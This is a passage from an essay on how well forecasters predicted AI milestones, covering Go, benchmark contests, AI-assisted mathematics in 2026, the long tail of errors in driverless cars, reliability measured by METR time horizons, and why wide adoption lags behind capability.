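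DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and then beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. The win over Lee came about eight years before Coulom's predicted date. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. DeepMind trained the first on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by having the program play against itself. AlphaGo still searched through possible moves, but the networks narrowed the search to a few good ones, which is what Simon and Newell had wanted their rules of thumb to do in chess.

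Coulom and Bostrom had judged the existing programs sensibly. They didn't foresee that a rich company would change the method within two years.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest with cash prizes on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. One test, MATH, consists of 12,500 problems from high school competitions. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The other two covered video recognition and the recognition of pictures altered to fool the program.

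The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The test's creators, who included Steinhardt, had extrapolated from existing models and estimated that a score of 40% would take a network with about 10<sup>35</sup> adjustable numbers, far more than anyone could build. But the forecasters predicted a score of about 52% by June 2025, which surprised Steinhardt.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
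| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Minerva, a Google model trained on scientific papers, nearly reached in one year the score on the MATH benchmark that forecasters had expected to take four. Google had it write many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. The forecasters weren't too cautious about everything, since progress on recognizing altered pictures was a little slower than they expected.

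### The 2022 tournament

A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and subject experts faced 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual results of four AI tests.

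| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance. That result alone wouldn't prove much, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but all four outcomes arrived earlier than forecast, and the superforecasters had given them an average chance of under 10%.

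The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about some other technologies. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. A new hydrogen plant must be financed, built and run for years before its costs fall, whereas a laboratory can raise an AI test score by training another model.

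Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat a program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it was better than extending the trend.

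The simple programs had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The extrapolation to 10<sup>35</sup> and Bostrom's for Go also extended trend lines, but both were too pessimistic because they followed the progress of one method, and researchers found a better one. The programs' success therefore doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted the AI scores by extending a trend line.

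### Todd's scoring of the past 18 months

Both contests began before ChatGPT, so one might expect later forecasts to have caught up. In October 2026, Todd checked this by comparing forecasts from 2025 with what had happened since. He used numbers from his March 2025 article, forecasts that he and others had made for the LEAP panel, and published revenue predictions.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
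|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

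Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so most people missed by more. The public did about as badly as the superforecasters and worse than the AI experts. Company leaders were the only group that generally expected progress too soon, and their six-month forecasts came true up to a year late.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks like a gain of two points, which suggests 6% next. But if the score is doubling, the next scores are 8%, 16% and 32%, and a test that seemed likely to last a decade is nearly solved after four more doublings.

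Todd has a stake in this result. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people to work on the risks of AI, and he argued in a 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics accused him of believing the companies' hype, and a finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress helps vindicate him. He also chose which forecasts to score. But he reports that he may have been too optimistic about revenue, and that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

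His "almost everyone" is also a little too broad. A self-selected group surveyed around the end of 2024 predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that the result was 40.7%. The group was also about right on research engineering tasks, but its forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. However, they were forecasting only about a year ahead, and one model had already scored 24% on FrontierMath when they answered.

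### Mathematics in 2026

Almost nobody foresaw the results AI would produce in mathematics in 2026. In January, the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI at about "the level of a contest problem," a view The Algorithmic Bridge called obsolete by May. That month, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In July, as Fortune (2026) reported, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939.

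On September 8 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down. The proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. The prize's written terms allow such a force, but Scientific American notes that many experts picture the problem without one and may call its use a loophole.

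On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the number of primes up to any given size follows a known formula. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

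In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them before counting how many had been resolved. This avoids counting only the famous cases, which is also a fault of lists of failed predictions. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 problems in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

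An older estimate gives a sense of how unusual that is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half remained open after a century. At that rate, the expected number of solutions among 100 problems in six months is

100 × (1 − 2<sup>−0.5/100</sup>) ≈ 0.35,

so the actual number was about 90 times higher. The two lists of problems differ, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

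Forecasters had expected a much longer wait. The table combines dates from Todd and Williams, Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026).

| Forecast | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 | September 2026 |
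| Metaculus, July 2026: someone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s | November 2026 |
| The mathematician Terence Tao, about October 2026: an AI-assisted proof of it | 2050 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus, days before the announcement | 2035 | November 2026 |
| Superforecasters, autumn 2026: another Millennium problem solved by the end of the year | 10% chance | November 2026 |

The researchers' forecast had been moving in the wrong direction. In the 2023 survey, their date for such a problem was 2050. Fourteen months later, they had pushed that date back by about four years, a slip ratio of more than 3, although the real event was by then only 21 months away.

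The Metaculus dates probably exaggerate how surprised the site's members were because, as Mowshowitz points out, many of them enter a forecast and never update it. Some forecasters had also expected progress on these problems. On Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 people put the chance at 58%, including solutions by humans. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would succeed in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy."

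Metaculus' question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) remains open. It requires an AI to solve a Millennium problem without help and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the resulting proof may never count.

Some people have suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than anyone thought. Häggström quotes a reply by Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, that if so, much more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than expected. Alessandro Maria Masullo's work gives the suggestion a little support. He has been writing a different proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it still has problems. The suggestion could explain a surprise about one problem, but it is a poor explanation for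 surprises about 32, unless mathematicians' whole sense of difficulty reflects what is difficult for people.

### What the early arrivals have in common

Go, school mathematics and research mathematics differ from driving partly because a person, or preferably a program, can check the answer. The rules of Go determine who won, MATH has an answer key, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. A company can therefore train a model on millions of attempts and reward the successful ones without paying a person to judge each. The collection of unsolved problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes only questions for which a program can verify a proposed solution.

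The work is also entirely digital, so nobody has to build anything to attempt a problem, and failures cost little. A low success rate can therefore still be useful. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that, for its October 6 release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, of which it described 63% as fully solved. That is about 234 full solutions, a success rate of 6%. The paper estimates, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is cheap for a problem that specialists had failed to solve. A driverless car with the same success rate would be useless, because passengers can't discard failed trips.

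Counterexamples, the easiest kind of result to check, made up a minority of AI's results. They accounted for 21% of OpenAI's 372 results, according to Leech and colleagues. djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

AI has progressed more slowly on digital work that is hard to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from models' test scores with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon measured at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. A model estimated to handle 33-hour tasks could therefore handle only tasks of about one hour at OpenAI. Part of the gap may come from the estimates, which Naam derived from other tests, but only an enormous error in them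 would explain all of it.

These features don't guarantee an early arrival. Chess is digital and easy to check, yet a computer became champion almost 30 years later than forecast. Theorem proving had the same features in 1957. They seem to speed progress only once researchers have a method that improves with more attempts and more computing, which the early programs lacked. Common features are also easy to find after the fact, so a fairer test would be to use them now to predict which milestones will come early, and then see whether they do.

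### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that getting computers to match adults at intelligence tests or checkers was fairly easy, while giving them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving was difficult or impossible. He attributed this, which became known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so efficient that people don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are bad at it, so it feels hard.

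When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, a DeepMind programmer, Aja Huang, sat opposite him and placed its stones on the board. By 2025, AI systems had achieved gold-medal-level scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but a decade after the match no robot can be trusted to clear up an unfamiliar kitchen.

Moravec's paradox is less reliable as a general law. Recognizing faces and objects is an ancient skill, but machines became good at it in the 2010s, well before they were good at research mathematics. The supply of training data may explain the pattern just as well as evolution does. The internet holds vast amounts of text and many pictures, but very few records of what a hand feels when it picks up a wet glass. If this shortage is the main obstacle, robots could improve quickly once companies collect such records. Moravec's observation is a good reason to distrust human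 intuition about which tasks are hard, but it can't be used to predict when machines will master them.

### Must AGI wait for driverless cars?

Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019) that AGI can't come before a car that drives itself anywhere, because a system with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive as well as a person. Chris Urmson had recently said that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to spread across the roads, which would put AGI no earlier than about 2049 to 2069. Brooks thought it would take much longer and gave 2300 as his own date.

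The first step is sound if AGI means matching people at everything, including driving. Replying to readers, Brooks called general intelligence "strictly a superset" of driving. But many forecasters define AGI more narrowly. The LEAP panel's definition covers only non-physical work, so a system could meet it without ever controlling a car. A machine can get far in research mathematics while remaining unable to drive, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in a few months.

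The dates are a bigger problem, because Urmson's 30 to 50 years described deployment, and Brooks used them to limit when a machine could first drive a car. One of Brooks's readers quoted interviews from the same period in which Urmson said he expected small driverless services within five years, followed by decades of gradual spread. Brooks answered, correctly, that those services would not be level 5. But the time needed to replace the world's cars has no bearing on when the capability could first arrive.

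Even a proper forecast for level 5 would not settle the matter, because Urmson was predicting how long engineers would need if they worked on driving directly. If AGI arrived in 2035 and learned to drive in a week, capable driving would arrive at most a week after AGI, and Urmson's forecast for level 5 would be wrong. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 therefore has to expect capable driving by about then, but has no reason to accept a date for driving that assumes AGI won't help.

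The argument works much better as a test of whether AGI has arrived. People usually learn to drive with tens of hours of practice, on top of what they already know about the world. If a company announces a system that matches people at all tasks, it should be able to teach that system to drive an ordinary car about as quickly.

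## Why the last errors take longest

In about 2014 Andrej Karpathy, the researcher whose own labels set the human score on ImageNet, got a ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car. It drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that driverless cars were still nowhere near done.

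The usual explanation for such a wait is the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures. A car can handle almost every mile and still meet these situations too often to drive unsupervised. We can state this argument mathematically and check how much delay it explains.

### The price of a power law

Suppose that a system's error rate falls as a power of *N*, the amount of data it has learned from:

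error rate ∝ *N*<sup>−*a*</sup>

To halve the errors, the data must then grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*a*</sup>, and to cut them tenfold, by 10<sup>1/*a*</sup>.

| Exponent *a* | Data needed to halve errors | Data needed to cut errors tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as much | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | About 2,200 times |
| 0.1 | About 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

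At an exponent of 0.3, a company that needed a million miles of driving to get down to one error in 100 would need about 2.2 billion miles for one in 1,000. For one in 10,000 it would need 4.6 trillion, which is more than all Americans drive in a year.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, an essay for the driving-technology company Mobileye, put the exponent for modern neural networks even lower, typically below 0.1. At 0.1, cutting the error from one in 100 to one in a million takes 10<sup>40</sup> times as much data. They trace the low exponent partly to the distribution of situations. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common situation is proportional to 1/*i*<sup>β</sup>, a β close to 1 means a very heavy tail. With β = 1.25, situations outside the million most common still make up nearly 3% of the total.

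If a network could learn each situation from a single example, the exponent would be (β − 1)/β, or 0.2 here. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua get half that because they also allow for ambiguous examples. Driving examples are ambiguous because there are several good ways to drive through most scenes, and a recording contains only one.

The 10<sup>40</sup> figure can't be a literal forecast. The exponents come largely from research on other kinds of network, and they describe average training error rather than crash rate. Waymo's cars already have fewer injury crashes than people do, after far less driving than any such formula implies they would need. But the figure does show that nobody can make a safe car just by recording more ordinary driving.

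### Rare events and the cars that meet them

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, think rarity itself matters more than the shape of the tail. A neural network learns by averaging the changes to its settings calculated from many examples. If one example in a million is dangerous, the other 999,999 add noise to the average but almost no information about danger. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that the variance is then at least a million times what it would be if the calculation ignored the ordinary examples. They describe the growth as exponential, but only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. When dangerous events are ten times rarer, the variance is ten times larger.

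Progress makes the problem worse, since a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Training only on the dangerous moments would help, but someone has to find them first. Liu and Feng (2022) point out in a preprint of the same paper that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what worked.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), the safety engineer Philip Koopman explains the effect of the tail with two imaginary cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and each then drives a billion test miles.

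| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met during the test | All of them, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix what they found | Perhaps no surprises left | 1.01 million |

The two cars start with the same failure rate, yet a billion miles of testing may perfect one but barely improves the other. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by test driving and fixing the failures that occur.

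A company could tell which car it had by counting repeats. If nobody fixed anything during the test, about 900 of the first car's 1,000 surprises would be of a kind the company had already seen. For the second car, the number would be about five. Koopman invented his numbers, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slides.

The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* reaches the same conclusion by counting combinations. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a new kind of failure, the post says, there are a trillion places for problems to occur. (There are actually about 1.2 billion different groups of six, which is still far too many to fix one at a time.) One reader replied that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that real failures are more like software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding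 one. The objection is fair, because the number of ways a car could fail is little guide to its failure rate unless one also knows how probable each is.

### Recognition errors fell steadily

If the last errors always took longest, progress on speech and images should have slowed as the error rates fell. The earlier figures for telephone speech, ImageNet and face searches allow a rough check.

| Test | Error rate | Years per halving |
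|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech, 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 4.3 |
| Telephone speech, 2000–2015 | 19.3% to 8.0% | 11.8 |
| Telephone speech, 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, 2012–2015 | 15.3% to 3.6% | 1.4 |
| Searches of face portraits, 2014–2018 | 4% to 0.2% | 0.9 |

Halving the error rate in speech recognition took longest in the middle of the period, and the rate was falling faster in 2017 than in the 1990s. The 1995 figure comes from an earlier test, so the first row is approximate. A power law relates errors to the amount of data, but the time each halving takes depends on how fast data, computing and methods improve. When researchers switched to deep neural networks, they reached the next halving sooner than the old trend implied.

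These tests are too small to capture much of the long tail of rare errors, though. A 21,000-word test can't measure an error that happens once in a million words. Most of the failures that lasted occurred outside the tests, with speakers and camera angles that were underrepresented in the training data. The long tail explains those failures well, but not the test scores that made headlines.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

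A rare failure also takes a long time to rule out. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. If a driverless car has the same rate, *r*, the chance that it covers *n* miles without a death is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than people, a tester needs a deathless run so long that a car with the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

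*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* = 3.00 ÷ (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

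A car twice as safe as a human driver will usually fail this test, because it has a 78% chance of at least one death in its first 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% is harder still, because a tester has to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, so it must have passed RAND's figure of 275 million over the summer. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its cars were in about three crashes that caused either over those miles, while human drivers in the same areas would have been in about 58. Even allowing for chance, that is a reduction of at least 85%. The data aren't sufficient for deaths alone, because Waymo would need about 435 million miles if just one of the three crashes was fatal. The comparison with RAND's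 figure is also rough, because RAND's rate covers all American roads, including freeways, and Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever caused it.

The formula also assumes that one unchanging driver covers all the miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) objects that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier experience. He is right in principle, but an update that undid years of progress would soon show up in the injury figures, which need far fewer miles than death figures to reveal a change.

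The difficulty of proving that driverless cars are safe explains only part of the delay. Waymo began public driverless rides in 2020, long before it could have proved anything about its rate of fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock had said that test-driving couldn't provide this proof in advance, and they recommended new testing methods and rules that adapt as evidence comes in. The difficulty of proof better explains why people still argue about safety now that the cars are on the road.

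### Chains of steps

Small error rates compound in tasks with many steps. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, since 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

The arithmetic assumes that errors occur at random and that nobody corrects them. METR's time horizons can be used to test the first assumption. If an AI had the same small chance, in every minute's worth of work, of a mistake that made it fail the task, the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the 80% and 50% horizons from METR's data file.

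| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

These are the latest models with both figures, and the strongest models of late 2026 are missing. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But every ratio is larger than the 3.1 that random slips would produce.

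METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers a likely reason. METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures therefore come partly from chance and partly from lacking some ability that certain tasks need. More careful work would reduce the chance failures, but the tasks GPT-5 always fails require a better model.

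METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending a METR-style curve to 99% for the early Mythos model gives a horizon of three to four minutes, compared with 17 hours at 50%. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it suggests why a model can do two days' work in a demonstration and still need someone to check the emails it writes.

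### The march of nines

Karpathy calls this a "march of nines." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and 99%, 99.9% and so on have to follow. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he told Patel. He loosely recalled that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

This is consistent with the power law if resources grow exponentially. Under the power law, each additional nine requires multiplying the data by a constant factor, and a company whose data doubles every year multiplies it by any given factor in a fixed time. With an exponent of 0.3, a nine would then take about 11 years, and with an exponent of 1, a little over three.

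METR's figures, which show very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, imply faster progress than Tesla's. If the length of task that models can complete at every success rate keeps doubling every 4.3 months, going from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length takes about 11 months, and going from 50% to 99% takes about three years. Each further nine takes about another year and a half, compared with about two years at Tesla, by Karpathy's account. Both estimates are imprecise, and METR's tasks are much less messy than driving in a city. Still, the estimates suggest that a long tail of errors delays a milestone by years rather than forever, as long as overall progress doesn't slow.

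The number of years needed depends on how many nines of reliability the job requires. Human drivers avoid a death on 99.9999989% of miles, which is almost eight nines. Few office tasks need to be nearly that reliable, but Karpathy thinks important software does, because one mistake could leak millions of people's personal data.

### When one success in a hundred is enough

A reliable checker reverses the arithmetic. If an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each try, and a program can recognize a correct proof, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries is

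1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%.

The failures did little harm, as with OpenAI's 4,000 open problems. That is probably a large part of why AI was proving famous conjectures in 2026 while still doing most of its driving in a few cities.

The calculation holds only if the AI has some chance of success on each try and the checker is very good. On the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, 300 more tries might have achieved nothing. Suppose the checker accepts every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. If 100 of 10,000 tries are correct, it accepts those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted proofs are wrong. The rarer the successes, the better the checker has to be, which is why Lean has mattered so much in mathematics.

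A checker also helps with chains of steps. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, steps that were 99% reliable become 99.9% reliable, and the chance of success on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. AI agents can benefit from this by running tests on their own code.

Engineers have tried to give cars a checker too. In a design that Koopman described in 2018, a complicated "doer" proposes how to drive, and a simple conventional program blocks anything outside limits that engineers have declared safe. The program can check whether the car is going too fast, but the method doesn't work for perception, because checking whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian means solving the same problem the doer had to solve. Koopman's diagram of how to validate each part of the car had three question marks in the box for machine learning.

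Waymo's remote staff do some of this checking. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), considers them essential and says that by employing them the industry has "already admitted defeat" on handling every rare event by software. But the car's software has to detect when it needs help, and machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations that are new to them. People also take time to understand a scene, perhaps tens of seconds, and a car approaching a junction can't wait that long.

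### Shortening the tail

Simulation lets a company test rare events more often. Engineers can generate a thousand versions of a child running out from behind a van without endangering anybody. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what engineers have thought of, so it misses edge cases, which are the things they didn't think of.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye describe an AI agent called Meteor that examines a driving model's failures and proposes what they have in common, for instance that the model misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. Meteor then searches millions of hours of video for similar scenes, or generates new ones, and checks whether the model fails on those too. If it does, the engineers train the model on that class of scene. Meteor looks for the class of scene the model handles worst. The standard method instead minimizes the average error, so a model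 can be wrong about every fallen motorcyclist and still score well.

This seems better than collecting more miles, because it removes a whole kind of failure at a time. If a few thousand kinds cover most of the danger, there are far fewer problems to fix than there are individual scenes. But the essay doesn't report how much Meteor has reduced errors on the road, and the company wants to sell the result.

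General-purpose models could also shorten the work on the last errors by giving a car some of the general knowledge that helps people learn to drive quickly. Liu and Feng include this among their remedies, and Patel put it to Karpathy as an objection. Much of the decade went into basic perception and enough common sense to cope with a stranger waving the car down a side road, and today's language and vision models provide these without special training. On this view, taking AI into a new line of work should be more like launching driverless cars in another city than like starting to develop them in 2009. Nvidia made a similar bet with Alpamayo, a set of models, simulation tools and data announced in January 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026).

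Karpathy was only half persuaded, since he thought the models were still fallible and had many gaps. Koopman is more doubtful, and gives an example of the common sense a car needs. The car should stop and then go if a person is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, but if a construction worker is holding a portable sign, it must wait until the worker turns it round. Everything in the two scenes is familiar, but the right action depends on how the elements are combined. Current general models probably answer this kind of question well, but a car has to answer it within a fraction of a second and be right almost every time.

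### Predictions that could fail

The long tail is a suspiciously convenient explanation because it can be applied to any delay after the event. Nobody had measured the exponent for driving when carmakers named their dates, so they couldn't have known whether the tail would add three years or thirty. Koopman's definition of an edge case makes this worse. It includes anything the training data underrepresents, however common it is in the world, and he adds that any car that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has by definition met an edge case. Under that definition, no mistake could count against the theory. Waymo's recalls have involved telephone poles and school buses, which aren't rare in any ordinary sense.

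The explanation also covers only some of the delays. Rare situations had little to do with the long wait for a computer chess champion, and they are only part of the reason radiologists kept their jobs and Cruise lost its permits.

A stricter version of the explanation, in which rare situations really are rare, can be tested. If driving has a heavy tail, most of Waymo's serious mistakes should still be of new kinds after hundreds of millions more miles. If the company published its failures by type and most were repeats, the tail would be short and the delay would need another cause, such as fixes that don't work. There is already some evidence of this in Austin, where Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses after software updates meant to prevent it.

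Cars should also fail in new ways in new places. Waymo's published safety figures come from cities without much snow, and it has only just opened in Denver. If its cars do as well there in their first winter as they do in Phoenix, with little extra preparation, either the tail of rare situations is shorter than Koopman believes or general models have begun to shorten it. A car that drives its owner unsupervised anywhere should come years after one that does so in a few districts. If Tesla meets its 2027 target for limited zones and removes the limits in 2028, the theory's most public prediction will have been wrong.

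For AI agents, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons should persist as both grow. A new model whose 80% horizon was nearly as long as its 50% horizon would show that reliability can arrive together with ability. Among tasks that people find similarly difficult, AI should become reliable first at those with an easy and trustworthy check, because it can retry until its work passes. That explanation would be very hard to defend if an AI could be trusted to negotiate contracts alone before it could reliably write programs that pass their tests.

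## Why use lags behind capability

A system reliable enough for its job may still take years to reach the people who could use it. Capability forecasts leave out most of that time because they predict only when some system will first be able to do the task.

### From a working system to wide use

| Step | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Somebody connects the system to existing records and software | A radiologist would need dozens of separate programs for a day's work |
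| Changed work processes | Managers divide up the work differently and staff learn the new way | In the Swedish trial, a risk score decided how many radiologists read a mammogram |
| Regulation | An authority permits the use | Tesla's supervised system still lacks approval across the European Union |
| Liability | Somebody agrees to pay for mistakes | The maker of IDx-DR, the eye-screening program, took this on itself |
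| Cost | The system becomes cheap enough to be worth buying | Microsoft's transcription cost about a fortieth of a human service's price |
| Trust | Users learn when to rely on the system | Some doctors seem to have assumed that mammograms without computer prompts were clean |
| Physical equipment | Companies build the cars, robots or data centers | Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025, after planning for up to 20,000 Jaguars |

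Capability forecasts usually include only one of these steps, cost. The researchers' surveys require machines to be cheaper than workers, while the LEAP panel's definition allows them to cost up to five times as much. It also requires a product on the market, but doesn't require anyone to have reorganized their work around it.

It is hard to know how far to trust an AI tool. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The models in both experiments are now old, but the results suggest that a company can't find out whether a tool helps just by asking the staff who use it.

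### Forty years of electric motors

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had once posed the same puzzle. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) reports that by 1900, about two decades after Edison's light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines.

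*An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) compiles census figures that show how long the benefits of electricity took to appear.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

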